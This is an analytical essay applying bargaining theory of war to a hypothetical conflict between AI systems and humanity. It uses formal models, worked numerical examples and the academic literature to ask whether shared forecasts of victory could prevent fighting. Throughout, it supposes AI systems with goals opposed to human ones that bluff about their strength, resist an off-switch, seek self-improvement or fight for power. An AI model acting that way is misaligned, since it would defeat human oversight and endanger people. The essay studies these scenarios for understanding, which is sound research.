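# Could superhuman AI forecasting make the outcome of an AI–human conflict predictable enough to prevent war?

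## The claim and the model of war behind it

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so both the winner and the loser would have done better to agree on the same result beforehand. The central puzzle in the study of war is why they so often fail to do so. Political scientists usually approach it through the bargaining model of war, in which two sides divide something of value either by agreement or by a war that destroys part of it.

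Some writers on artificial intelligence conclude from this model that AI could prevent wars. If AI systems become extremely good at forecasting, both sides in a dispute could learn in advance who would win a war and how much damage it would do, and they would then have no reason to fight. This would apply to wars between states and to a war between AI systems and humanity.

### How the model works

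The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), illustrates the puzzle with an example about money. Two people may keep $100 if they can agree on a split. Either can instead choose "war", which costs each of them $20 and gives each a 50% chance of taking the whole sum. War is worth $30 to each on average (half of $100, less $20), so neither should accept less, but any split from $31/$69 to $69/$31 is better than war for both.

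The same reasoning applies to a conflict between an AI side, A, and a human side, B. Everything in dispute has a total value of 1. A would win a war with probability p, and B with probability 1 − p. The war would destroy a fraction d of the disputed value, and the winner would take the remaining 1 − d. On average, war is therefore worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B.

A will accept any share of at least p(1 − d). B will accept any division that leaves it at least (1 − p)(1 − d), so A's share can be at most 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d), which equals p(1 − d) + d. Both sides therefore prefer a division to war if it gives A a share between p(1 − d) and p(1 − d) + d. The width of this bargaining range is d, the value that fighting would waste.

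Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (AI & Society, 2025) uses the example p = 0.5 and d = 0.2. War is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to each side, so neither has a reason to fight if A gets between 0.4 and 0.6. (The archived version of the paper gives the upper end of this range as (1 − p)(1 − d), apparently by mistake. That expression is the smallest share B will accept, and using it here would shrink the range to a single point.) If A is much weaker, with p = 0.05 and the same d, it still gets something, but the range falls to between 0.04 and 0.24.

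Fearon's result requires three assumptions. A true p must exist, even if nobody knows it. Both sides must be risk-neutral or risk-averse, so that neither prefers a 50% chance of everything to a certain half. The thing in dispute must also be divisible, which seems doubtful for a throne, for example, but Fearon replies that rivals can nearly always pay each other, link one issue to another or take turns. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) goes further and argues that supposedly indivisible issues are really cases where a side can't commit to a deal, which leaves two standard causes of breakdown.

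### Two ways for bargaining to fail

An information failure is a breakdown of bargaining because the sides hold different beliefs about strength, costs or resolve (willingness to bear the costs of fighting for what is in dispute). The best-known version comes from the historian Geoffrey Blainey, who wrote in *The Causes of War* (1973) that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength." According to his publisher, Simon & Schuster, Blainey studied more than 200 years of conflict and found that opposing leaders usually held contradictory expectations, with each expecting to win or at least avoid defeat. Kirkus Reviews reported that he also found that a clear preponderance of power kept the peace better than a balance did. That fits the thesis, since the two sides have little reason to disagree about who would win when one is much stronger.

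In the money example, if both players feel sure of winning, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 gives both of them $80. Smaller disagreements do less harm, and how much the players can disagree and still reach a deal depends on the cost of war.

Fearon accepts the mechanism but thinks Blainey should also have explained why two rational governments would disagree at all, since the reason is not obvious. He considers three possibilities. Leaders may get carried away by patriotic emotion. Analysts may draw different conclusions from the same facts because war is too complicated for them. Or one side may have private information, meaning that it knows something about its own strength, plans or resolve that the other does not.

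A very good forecaster would help correct misjudgments caused by emotion or complexity. Private information is harder to deal with, because nobody can put hidden facts into an estimate, and the side that holds them often has reason to keep them hidden. Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders felt almost certain of victory. The Japanese chief of staff, who had far better intelligence, put the chances at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan could not correct Russia's estimate by announcing that its army was better than it looked, because the Russians had no reason to believe it, and revealing its plan of attack would have ruined the plan.

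Agreement about p is also not enough by itself to prevent war. Suppose both sides accept p = 0.5 and war is worth 0.4 to the AI side, but the AI side does not know how much the human side minds its losses. A human side that minds them a good deal would concede 0.6, while a more resolute one would concede only 0.52 and fight over anything beyond that. The AI side can safely demand 0.52, or demand 0.6 and risk war. The larger demand has the higher expected value whenever the AI side puts the chance of facing the softer opponent above 60%, so it can rationally accept a risk of nearly 40% of a war whose odds nobody disputes. These numbers are only an illustration, but Fearon proves the general point, against Blainey, that war does not require disagreement about relative power.

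Bargaining can also break down because of a commitment problem, even when both sides know everything. A deal that both prefer to war exists, but one side cannot be trusted to keep it, usually because power is shifting. Goldstein describes this with two rounds of bargaining, where the winner of a war in the first round also takes the prize in the second. Suppose each prize is worth 1, d is 0.2, and the AI side's chance of winning is 0.2 now and 0.8 later. If the human side fights now, it can expect 0.8 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.28. If it waits, the AI side can offer it at most the whole of today's prize, worth 1. Tomorrow, the stronger AI side need leave it only 0.16, which is what the human side could then expect from fighting. Waiting brings at most 1.16, so the human side attacks.

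Both sides would do better than war if the human side took all of today's prize and half of tomorrow's. The human side would get a total of 1.5, and the AI side would get 0.5 instead of the 0.32 it can expect from war now. But once the AI side is stronger, nothing would force it to hand over half of tomorrow's prize. In Fearon's analysis, the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. It does so even though both sides agree about relative power, and partly because they agree. An accurate forecast of the AI side's growth would not remove this motive, and might alert the human side to its coming decline. Fearon finds a related problem when striking first brings a large advantage, because each side then has a reason to break any peace before the other does.

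### Goldstein on AI and humanity

Goldstein's analysis covers AI systems that have goals that conflict with human goals, can reason strategically (anticipate what others will do and plan around it), and have roughly human-level power. They don't need a state of their own. The AI side could be one very capable agent, a swarm of identical copies, or a corporation of AIs, provided it could sustain large-scale violence for a purpose. He also allows for civil war inside existing countries.

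The condition about power limits the argument to what Goldstein calls a wide "middle" of the range of AI capabilities. AI systems much weaker than humans pose little threat, and vastly stronger ones would have no need to bargain. Goldstein compares the second case to people stepping on ant-hills, because the stronger side has less and less to lose from conflict as the disparity grows. If AI systems pass through that middle quickly, the model will apply only briefly.

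Within the model, he expects the two sides to disagree about p, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and there have been no earlier AI–human wars to learn from. He then considers the optimists' reply that the two sides may still arrive at the same odds if victory is equally hard for both to estimate. This reply holds within the model, because the bargaining range depends on agreement, and two sides that share an estimate of p can settle just as easily when that estimate is poor.

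Goldstein gives three reasons why AIs and humans might still disagree about who would win. They may analyse the same data by such different methods that their predictions diverge. Humans are also likely to be overconfident, because many doubt that an AI could ever be a real agent, and a leader who shares that doubt will in effect treat human victory as certain. Finally, both sides have the usual incentive to bluff, and bluffing may work better than usual when so little is known about what AI systems can do. A forecast that both sides trusted might correct the overconfidence and replace the diverging methods. It would help much less with bluffing, because the bluffer knows something the forecaster does not.

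Disagreement is only part of his case for expecting war. He thinks AI power will grow fast and sometimes in jumps, which creates the commitment problem just described. Some of the most likely subjects of negotiation would also shift power, since accepting an off-switch would make an AI weaker and gaining even a limited right to self-improvement would make it stronger. He also expects that a war would be hard to keep limited once it had begun. Human enemies have often limited their fighting by observing recognisable boundaries, such as a coast or the distinction between soldiers and civilians, but an AI side may have no territory or civilians to make such restraint mutual.

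To address information failures, Goldstein proposes better tests of militarily relevant capabilities, more research into the inner workings of AI systems, wargames, and AI systems that analyse data in ways similar to human reasoning. For the other problems, he suggests capping the growth of AI capabilities, giving AI systems a territory, and bringing them into democratic institutions. The archived paper does not discuss AI forecasting as a remedy, and wargames are the closest of its proposals.

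### The optimistic claim

Spelled out, the hope that forecasting could fill this gap is a chain of steps:

1. AI systems can estimate p and d well.
2. The AI side and the human side both receive the estimate.
3. Both believe it.
4. Their agreement restores a range of settlements that both prefer to war.
5. They settle on something within that range.

The claim raises three questions that need separate answers: whether the forecast can be accurate, whether both sides would believe it, and whether shared belief would be enough for peace.

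The blogger Scott Alexander makes a similar argument in his essay *The Hour I First Believed*, which the reference page *Values handshakes* quotes at length. He imagines two superintelligences from different galaxies, one that wants to turn the universe into paperclips and one that prefers thumbtacks. Both might predict well enough to "know who would win the war and how before actually fighting", which would make the fighting unnecessary. If they agree that the odds are 60–40, they could rewrite themselves into a single successor that pursues the two goals in a 60–40 mix.

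Alexander's story depends heavily on its conditions. He stipulates that both parties know and agree on the odds, and both are superhuman predictors. He offers the merger to superintelligences that trust each other. In a dispute between AI and humanity, humans might have to trust a machine's forecast, perhaps their opponent's, and they cannot rewrite themselves into a joint successor.

A more cautious version concerns the United States and China. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes a case in which both powers think they have a 50% chance of winning a race for decisive superiority in AI. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Assuming logarithmic utility, under which each additional unit matters less the more a power already has, the gamble is worth the same to each power as a guaranteed 100 units, while an even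 split would give each 5,000. The gain from a deal is largest at even odds and shrinks almost to nothing as one side's victory becomes certain.

A better forecast may also favor one side more heavily, which complicates the optimistic claim. In the simple model, the range keeps its width d whatever p is. But in Forethought's example, much of the gain comes from the fear of losing nearly everything, and a power that is 99% sure of winning has little fear of that. Forethought treats enforcement as a further problem and suggests that AI systems might one day hold their own builders to a deal.

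Forecasters distinguish two qualities of a good forecast, calibration and resolution. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70% to each of a hundred events, about seventy of them should happen. Resolution is how well the probabilities separate events that happen from events that do not. Suppose ten of a hundred disputes end in war. A forecaster who gives every dispute a 10% chance of war has perfect calibration but no resolution. Another forecaster gives 90% to ten of the disputes, nine of which end in war, and about 1% to the other ninety, one of which does. These forecasts are also well calibrated, but their higher resolution makes them far more useful.

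The optimistic claim depends on an estimate of p. This estimate is a conditional forecast, a prediction of what will happen if a stated condition holds, such as "If war breaks out this year, the AI side has a 30% chance of winning." If the two sides settle instead of fighting, nobody finds out whether the 30% was right.

Resolution matters even though the bargaining range requires only that the two sides agree on the odds. Suppose a forecaster with an excellent record gives the AI side a 0.5 chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of the disputed value. The human side believes the forecast and will concede up to 0.6 of the value. But the AI side has a weapon the forecaster doesn't know about, and knows that its real chance is 0.9. War is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 to the AI side, so it rejects every offer the human side is willing to make.

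## Theory: how much agreement peace requires

In the hidden-weapon example, the two sides' estimates of the AI side's chances differed by 40 percentage points, and no settlement could satisfy both. They might have reached a deal if the gap had been smaller, and the model gives an exact limit on how large it can be.

Call the AI side's estimate of its own chance of winning p_A, and the human side's estimate of that same chance p_B. The AI side will take no less than p_A(1 − d). The human side will concede no more than p_B(1 − d) + d. The bargaining range is empty when the first figure exceeds the second, which happens when

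p_A − p_B > d/(1 − d).

With d = 0.2, the two sides' estimates can differ by at most 0.2/0.8, or 25 percentage points. Suppose the AI side thinks it has a 0.6 chance of winning, while the human side puts the AI side's chance at 0.4. The AI side then wants a share of at least 0.48 and the human side will concede up to 0.52, so they can settle even though each thinks it would probably win. If the AI side's estimate rises to 0.7, it wants at least 0.56, which is more than the human side will concede.

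| Share of the value that war destroys (d) | Largest gap in estimates that still allows a deal |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | about 2 points |
| 0.1 | about 11 points |
| 0.2 | 25 points |
| one third | 50 points |
| one half or more | any gap |

If war would destroy at least half of the disputed value, some settlement is acceptable to both sides however much they disagree about p. Even if both were certain of victory, each would expect to be left with at most half, and an even split gives them that without fighting. Peace requires the closest agreement when a war would be quick and destroy little. If it would destroy only 2% of the disputed value, the two sides' estimates must lie within about two percentage points of each other, which is hard to achieve for a kind of war that has never happened. Goldstein thinks an AI–human war might be fought largely over access to information and control of the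 internet. If such a war left most of the disputed value intact, it would fall near the top of the table.

The limit depends on the two sides' beliefs about damage as well as victory. Two sides whose estimates of p differ by 20 points can settle if both expect a war to destroy a fifth of the value. If a trusted forecaster then persuades them both that the damage would be only a tenth, the limit drops to 11 points and they can no longer settle.

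The two sides can settle without being certain, or even right, about their chances. Suppose the AI side's true chance of winning is 0.8 but both sides accept a forecast of 0.5. With d = 0.2, they will settle on a share for the AI side between 0.4 and 0.6. War would really be worth 0.64 to the AI side, so the error leaves it worse off, but it leads to war only if the AI side discovers it. Disagreement doesn't prevent a settlement when each side underrates its own chances, because each will then accept less. No share is acceptable to both sides when their estimates of their own chances add up to too much, and one side's overconfidence can be enough to cause that. In the same example, an AI side that learned its true chance would want at least 0.64, while a human side that still believed the forecast of 0.5 would concede no more than 0.6. A side may refuse to settle even if it thinks it will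 probably lose. An AI side that gives itself a 40% chance will refuse every offer from a human side that gives it 10%, since it wants at least 0.32 and the human side will concede no more than 0.28.

### Whether rational opponents can both be optimistic

In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that two rational people with the same prior beliefs cannot "agree to disagree". If each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end, the two estimates must be equal, even when they rest on different private evidence. Each person's estimate gives the other person evidence. By the same reasoning, a government ought to become less confident of winning when it learns that its enemy is confident.

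*Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay 2007) applies this reasoning to war and illustrates it with dice. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own result. If both then agree to play, the player with the higher number wins a point from the other, and each pays a small fee. If either declines, nothing happens. A naive Alice would play with a 4, which beats a random roll more often than it loses. But Bob reasons the same way and won't play with a 3 or less, so when he agrees to play, her 4 can at best tie. Both players should therefore decline with a 4. Then a 5 can at best tie, so they should decline with a 5 too. That leaves only the 6s, which would always tie and lose the fee, so nobody ever plays.

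Their general theorem has the same structure. It assumes that both sides share a prior, that war is costly, that war happens only if both choose to "stand firm", and that either side can instead trigger a settlement whose terms do not depend on who asked for it. Under these assumptions, war never occurs in equilibrium. If it did, each side would have to expect more from war than from settling, on average across the situations in which they fight. But their chances of winning add up to 1, as do their shares in the settlement. Since war has costs, they cannot both expect more from war than from settling.

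The result still holds under some kinds of irrationality, including when leaders ignore bad news, and under some differences in priors. But Fey and Ramsay say that the assumption of a common prior "plays a critical role" in their analysis, and that some pairs of differing priors may lead to war. This matters for AI and humanity because Goldstein worries that the two may analyse the same data by very different methods, which is close to starting from different priors.

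Slantchev and Tarar's *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* disputes a different assumption in Fey and Ramsay's model, that either side can prevent war by choosing to negotiate. In their example, the two sides are equally likely to win, and war is worth a quarter of the prize to each after costs. The available settlement gives one side four fifths of the prize and the other one fifth. The second side would rather fight, but in Fey and Ramsay's model it can't if the first chooses to negotiate. Both sides know everything in this example, so the assumption prevents war regardless of their beliefs.

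They also think the comparison with betting is misleading. A gambler with a strong hand wants to look weak, and one with a weak hand has no reason to bet, so willingness to bet is good evidence of strength. In a crisis, the weak side also has a reason to look strong, because it may win concessions by bluffing. Willingness to fight is therefore much poorer evidence of strength, and the reasoning that kept players from betting in the dice game doesn't apply.

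Part of the dispute is over what counts as war by mutual optimism. Fey and Ramsay accept that a war can follow when one side makes a firm offer to an opponent of unknown strength. They deny that such a war counts, because the refusal reveals that the opponent is strong, and the side that made the offer would then rather settle. If the two sides had a hotline, they argue, one of them would call. Slantchev and Tarar reply that the side that made the offer may still be quite optimistic after a refusal. Suppose the opponent's chance of winning could be a quarter, a half or three quarters. The side making offers may begin with one that only the weakest type would accept, conclude from the refusal that it probably faces the middle type, and make a second offer that the strongest type would also reject. Slantchev and Tarar then model the hotline by letting the side that is content with the status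 quo reopen talks whenever war threatens. In that model, this side never concedes anything, because its opponent cannot fight without its consent.

Fey and Ramsay (2011) argue in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* that mutual optimism is neither always necessary nor always sufficient for war in models where either side can start one. These models presumably fit an AI–human conflict, since neither side would need the other's permission to attack. The 2007 theorem therefore offers little reassurance about such a conflict.

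### Offers to an opponent of unknown strength

A numerical example shows how the firm offer discussed in both papers works. Suppose the human side makes a single offer, which the AI side must accept or answer with war. The AI side knows its own strength, but the human side knows only that the AI side's chance of winning is either 0.3 or 0.6, and that a war would destroy a fifth of the value.

A weak AI side will accept 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and a strong one will accept 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Offering 0.48 always prevents war and leaves the human side with 0.52. Offering 0.24 leaves the human side with 0.76 if the AI side is weak, but a strong AI side refuses, and the war is then worth only 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to the human side.

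Let q be the probability that the AI side is strong. The low offer is worth 0.76 − 0.44q to the human side on average, which exceeds the 0.52 from the safe deal whenever q is below 0.24/0.44, or about 55%. This agrees with the general formula in Slantchev and Tarar, where the threshold is the difference between the two acceptable offers divided by the sum of that difference and the total cost of war. A human side that thinks a strong opponent is only 50% likely will knowingly accept an even chance of war, because the low offer is worth 0.54 on average and the safe deal only 0.52.

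This gamble is less attractive when war is more destructive, but it can still be worth taking. If war would destroy half of the value, the low offer is the human side's better choice only when the probability of a strong opponent is below about 23%. If war would destroy 2%, that threshold rises to about 94%. A bargaining gamble can therefore lead even to a war so destructive that no disagreement about p could make it unavoidable.

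### When a better forecast raises the risk of war

A perfect forecast would make the gamble safer, because the human side would know which opponent it faced and could offer exactly enough to avoid war. But an imperfect forecast can make war more likely than no forecast at all.

Suppose the human side initially believes there is a 60% chance that the AI side is strong. That is above the threshold, so it offers 0.48 and there is no risk of war. It then receives an informative but fallible forecast, which is equally likely to raise its estimate to 80% or lower it to 40%. At 80% it still offers 0.48, but at 40% it offers only 0.24, and in 40% of those cases the AI side is strong and fights. The forecast has therefore raised the overall probability of war from zero to 20%.

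Both beliefs can be perfectly calibrated, and the forecast has more resolution than the flat 60% it replaced. It raises the human side's expected share from 0.52 to 0.552 and lowers the AI side's from 0.48 to 0.408. The AI side's share falls entirely because a weak AI side no longer always gets the generous offer. A strong one can expect 0.48 whether it accepts that offer or fights, so the human side bears the losses from war. A human government would therefore have good reason to pay for a forecast that raised the risk of war.

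The effect of a forecast depends on the human side's initial belief. If that belief starts at 40%, the human side would make the low offer without a forecast and face a 40% risk of war. A forecast that moved the belief to 60% or 20% with equal chance would cut that risk to 10%, because at 60% the human side would offer enough to satisfy either type. These figures are illustrative calculations from the model, and no one has estimated how often real disputes would start on each side of the threshold.

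*Learning to Fight* (Fey 2015) describes a 2012 model by Arena and Wolford in which a country chooses how much to spend on arms and on intelligence, then receives an imperfect signal of its opponent's strength. The country can rationally buy intelligence even though the signal may lead to a higher risk of war than if it had bought none. In the illustration above, by contrast, the forecast is free.

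Fey removes the choice as well, and finds that learning alone can have the same effect. In his basic model, a country starts out treating every chance of winning from 0 to 1 as equally likely. It then gets one piece of news, which is more likely to be good the stronger the country is. Suppose a war would cost each side a tenth of the prize. Without news, the country demands 0.9 of the prize and the risk of war is 80%. After bad news it lowers its demand to 0.7, but its opponent is now more likely to be strong enough to refuse even that, and the risk rises to 84%. The risk rises even though the variance of the country's beliefs has fallen by a third.

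Fey shows that there is an even chance that news will make war more likely, not that it does so on average. In the example above, good news cuts the risk to about 67%, so the average over both kinds of news is just under 76%, lower than the original 80%. Fey also agrees that enough information would eventually bring the risk of war to zero. He contrasts his model with an earlier one by Reed, in which less uncertainty means less war. Reed held expected strength fixed while the uncertainty shrank, but real news changes both, and a government that learns it is stronger than it thought will usually ask for more.

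Governments may also not collect the information. Lindsey (2016) argues in a dissertation on diplomacy and intelligence that states will often fail to gather information about their opponents or to disclose information about themselves, so uncertainty can still lead to war even when states are able to learn.

### What the odds of victory leave out

Even a perfect forecast of who would win doesn't reveal either side's resolve, since two governments with the same odds may mind their losses very differently. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024), a survey of the formal literature, distinguishes private information about military capabilities, which determine how a war is likely to end, from private information about preferences, which determine what each side thinks of that ending.

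The distinction gives the optimists some of their best support. Baliga and Sjöström explain that when both sides know the balance of power and only their costs are private, a mediator can guarantee peace by proposing to divide the disputed value in proportion to military strength. If the AI side has a chance p of winning, it gets a share p. War would give it p minus some cost, so it accepts the proposal however large or small that cost is, and the human side accepts for the same reason. If neither side gains by striking first, they don't need a binding treaty, because each prefers its share to war.

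No such procedure exists when strength itself is private. A strong side will fight unless it receives a large share, but a weak side will then claim to be strong, and the only way to discourage that is to attach some risk of war to the larger share. In the screening example, suppose the human side thinks there is only a 10% chance that the AI side is strong. An offer of 0.48 would satisfy either type but leave the human side with 0.52. Fighting an opponent of unknown strength is worth 0.536 to the human side, so it would rather fight than make that offer.

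If a forecast made p known to both sides, a mediator could therefore reliably settle a dispute that no procedure could reliably settle before, but the two sides would not have to use the mediator. In the earlier example where both accepted p = 0.5, an even split would have suited every party, and the only danger came from an AI side that hoped to get 0.6 from a soft opponent. A side that can make an ultimatum may still be tempted to ask for too much when it is unsure of the other's resolve.

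### War when both sides know everything

The remaining cases involve no ignorance. Powell criticises his field for studying mainly models in which full information guarantees peace, and argues that scholars who rely on them misread some wars. Britain was unsure of Hitler's aims through much of the 1930s and made a series of concessions that it hoped would satisfy him. As it learned more about those aims, after Germany occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia, it became more willing to fight. A few days before the war, the British foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote of Hitler's demand for land in the East, "I don't see any way of accommodating him." Powell thinks the rival explanation, that Hitler misjudged Britain's resolve, fits 1939 better than it fits Germany's plans for an all-out attack in the summer of 1940.

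Long civil wars raise the same difficulty. Powell cites Fearon's finding that of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. Fearon judges that after a few years of fighting, both sides usually understand each other's capabilities and resolve quite accurately. If he is right, something other than ignorance keeps these wars going, although a war's length alone cannot show what the fighters knew.

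Powell's main answer is the commitment problem, especially when it comes from a large, rapid shift in power. Goldstein's two-round example illustrated this mechanism, and changing its numbers shows how much depends on the size of the shift. Suppose the AI side's chance of winning still rises from 0.2 to 0.8, but war destroys only a tenth of the value.

The human side can expect 0.8 × 0.9 × 2 = 1.44 from fighting now. If it waits, it can get at most the whole first prize, worth 1, plus what the stronger AI side leaves it in the second round, which is its value for war then, 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The total is only 1.18, so it attacks. If the AI side's chance of winning were going to rise only to 0.4, waiting could bring the human side up to 1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 1.54, and the two sides could keep the peace. The human side attacks if the AI side's second-round chance will be above about 0.51.

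The calculation assumes that both sides are risk-neutral and give the second prize the same weight as the first. It also assumes that the AI side can give the human side no more than the first prize in the first round, and that nobody can enforce a promise about the second. The AI side makes the last offer. In Powell's setup, the declining side makes the offers and keeps everything saved by avoiding war, which raises the value of waiting to 1.28 in the first case and 1.64 in the second. The conclusions stay the same, but the turning point rises to about 0.62.

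A human side that wrongly expected the AI side's chance to stay at 0.2 would have no reason to attack, so an accurate forecast could start this war. Goldstein expects AI power to grow partly because of scaling laws, the regular relationship between a model's accuracy and the computing power and data used to train it. If such laws also predict military strength, which is a much bigger assumption, humans might see their decline coming well in advance.

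Powell also analyses a version with endless rounds, where the shift happens once and lasts. If both sides care enough about the future, the human side fights whenever the AI side's chance of winning is due to rise by more than d/(1 − d). The same limit applies to disagreement, since no deal is acceptable to both sides if their estimates of today's odds differ by more than this. When war destroys a tenth of the value, the limit is about 11 percentage points. The rise from 0.2 to 0.4, which was harmless over two rounds, leads to war here because even a whole round's prize can't make up for smaller shares in every later round.

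Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why a rising state does not limit its own future strength so that its rival has nothing to fear. He notes that states often do, by creating demilitarised zones or abandoning weapons programmes. Forecasting might help, since the two sides would need to know how tight the limit had to be. In the two-round example, with the AI side making the last offer, capping its chance of winning below 0.51 would remove the motive for attack. But the human side would have to be confident that the cap would hold, and the cap is a promise about the future, like the one that failed before.

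Powell mentions another cause of war, unrelated to shifting odds. Keeping the peace can be expensive, because each side must maintain enough force to deter the other. Suppose an AI side and a human side together spent 3% of the disputed value every year on guarding against each other. A war that destroyed 20% of the value, if it ended the threat, would cost less than seven years of that spending.

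## Theory: forecasts that change what they predict

The outcome of a war depends on what each side does, and each side decides what to do partly by predicting the other. Both sides can also react to a published forecast, which makes it a reflexive prediction, one that changes the event it predicts because the people or systems concerned respond to it. The examples so far have left this out by treating p as a fixed fact that a good enough forecaster could discover.

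### Holmes and Moriarty

The economist Oskar Morgenstern illustrated the problem with a Sherlock Holmes story, which he discussed in 1928 and 1935, according to Sakai, a professor emeritus at Shiga University. Holmes boards a train from London to Dover, where he can cross to the Continent. As it pulls out, he sees his enemy, Professor Moriarty, on the platform and assumes Moriarty will hire a special train and overtake him. The train stops only at Canterbury on the way. Each man must choose where to get off without knowing the other's choice, and if they choose the same station, Moriarty will kill Holmes.

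Morgenstern used Sherlock Holmes's flight from Moriarty to argue that the idea of perfect foresight contradicts itself, as the economics blog Uneasy Money recounts in *Correct Foresight, Perfect Foresight, and Intertemporal Equilibrium* (2017). If Moriarty expects Holmes to take the train to Dover, he will go there too. Holmes can foresee this and get off at Canterbury, but Moriarty can foresee that as well, and so on without end. Whichever stations they choose, one of them would change his mind if he knew the other's choice.

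Morgenstern and the mathematician John von Neumann later solved the problem in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). Carter (1988) reproduces their payoffs in *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*. Moriarty gets 100 if he catches Holmes at either station. He gets 0 if he goes to Dover while Holmes escapes at Canterbury, and −50 if he stops at Canterbury while Holmes goes on to Dover and leaves the country. Holmes wants Moriarty's payoff to be as low as possible.

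In their solution, each man uses a mixed strategy, which means he chooses at random with set probabilities so that his opponent can't exploit a pattern. Moriarty has a 60% chance of going to Dover, and Holmes has a 60% chance of getting off at Canterbury. If Holmes goes to Dover, Moriarty's average payoff is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 = 40. If Holmes gets off at Canterbury, it is 0.4 × 100 = 40, so Holmes can't do better by changing his plan. Moriarty's average payoff is also 40 whichever station he chooses, so he can't do better either. They meet at Dover 24% of the time and at Canterbury 24% of the time, so Moriarty catches Holmes 48% of the time. Holmes gets abroad 16% of the time, and in the remaining 36% he evades Moriarty at Canterbury but is still in England.

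Both men can work out the 48% and agree on it without knowing where the other will get off. This supports the optimists' case, because the bargaining range depends on the odds of victory, and the two sides can agree on those odds without predicting each other's moves. Even if Holmes told Moriarty his percentages in advance, Moriarty couldn't average more than 40 as long as Holmes kept the result of the draw secret.

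In a footnote that Carter quotes, von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that Holmes is "as good as 48% dead" when his train leaves London. They also recalled Morgenstern's earlier suggestion that the trip was unnecessary, because the loser could be determined before it started. This is close to what the optimists claim about war. Carter objects that this confuses the odds with the outcome, since Holmes will end up either alive or dead, and thinks Holmes should insist on playing the game out. But Holmes is in an unusually bad position to settle, because his life is at stake and he can't give up part of it. Two sides that can divide what they are fighting over could use the odds to set the terms of a deal.

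### Opponents who do not know what the other wants

The 48% figure depends on both men knowing the payoffs. If Moriarty minded Holmes's escape to the Continent twice as much, at −100, he would catch Holmes about 44% of the time. That difference is small, but *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) shows that not knowing an opponent's payoffs can make the opponent permanently hard to predict.

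Foster and Young use the game of matching pennies, in which two players each turn a penny to heads or tails. One player wins if the pennies match, and the other wins if they don't. When the prize is a dollar, each player chooses heads half the time and knows that the other does too. They then replace the dollar with prizes such as an ice cream cone or a milk shake, and only the player who receives a prize knows how much it is worth to him. The players repeat the game every day and try to learn each other's habits.

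A rational player will randomise only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same to him, given what he expects the other player to do. He bases that expectation on the finite record of past play, and the chance that his private tastes make the two options exactly equal is zero. So he will always choose one without randomising. But if both players do this and predict each other correctly, the one who is about to lose will switch, which means at least one of them must be predicting badly.

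This version of the argument assumes that the players care only about today's game. Foster and Young prove a similar result for players who care about the future, if the uncertainty about payoffs is small enough and the players learn only from each other's observable actions. With probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other, meaning that his average error never shrinks to zero. According to the published version of *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), prediction fails "a positive fraction of the time", which might be a small fraction.

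The theorem doesn't rule out prediction in every case. Its proof requires perfect rationality, so it doesn't apply to a player who ignores tiny differences in payoff and keeps randomising. It also doesn't apply to a side that learns from more than its opponent's actions, for example by reading the opponent's messages or inspecting the inner workings of the opponent's AI systems. Foster and Young point out that an outside observer may find regularities in average behavior that the players can't use to predict each other. A neutral forecaster might therefore estimate the long-run odds correctly if the two sides repeated a contest many times, but an AI–human war would probably have no such record of repeated contests.

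### Forecasts that everyone hears

*The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) asked whether a public prediction can be correct if people change their behavior when they hear it. Herbert Simon asked the same question about election polls that year. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) explains their shared answer. Let x be the number the forecaster announces and R(x) the true value once people have reacted. A correct public forecast is a fixed point, a number for which R(x) = x. One always exists if R is bounded and continuous, where continuous means that a small change in the announcement never makes the outcome jump.

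If the forecaster announces a probability of 0, the true chance can't be lower than the forecast, and if the forecaster announces 1, it can't be higher. If the true chance changes smoothly as the announced probability goes from 0 to 1, the two must be equal at some point in that range.

Suppose a forecaster announces a chance x that the AI side would win a war. A higher number alarms the human side and makes it prepare harder, so that the AI side's true chance is, say, 0.8 − 0.5x. Announcing 0.8 cuts the true chance to 0.4, and announcing 0.4 makes it 0.6. Both forecasts are wrong because people believed them. The correct forecast solves x = 0.8 − 0.5x, which gives about 0.53, and it remains correct after both sides hear it and react.

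Now suppose that the human side arms only if the public forecast gives the AI side at least a 0.5 chance of winning, and that arming cuts that chance from 0.7 to 0.3. A forecast of 0.7 leads the human side to arm, which makes the true chance 0.3, while a forecast of 0.3 leaves it at 0.7. No public forecast can be correct, and the best one, 0.5, is wrong by 20 percentage points.

Whether an error of this size prevents a settlement depends on how much war would destroy. Suppose the AI side believes the forecast of 0.5, while the human side knows that it has armed and that the true figure is 0.3. The two sides can still settle if war would destroy a fifth of the disputed value, but not if it would destroy only a tenth.

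Decisions such as whether to mobilise are often yes-or-no, so jumps like this may be common. However, the forecaster may not know exactly what announcement would make the human side arm. If the trigger is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, then after an announcement of 0.5 the true figure is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7. These average 0.5, so the announcement correctly describes what the forecaster knows. But the human side knows its own trigger and therefore which figure is true, so it does not share the uncertainty that makes a correct forecast possible.

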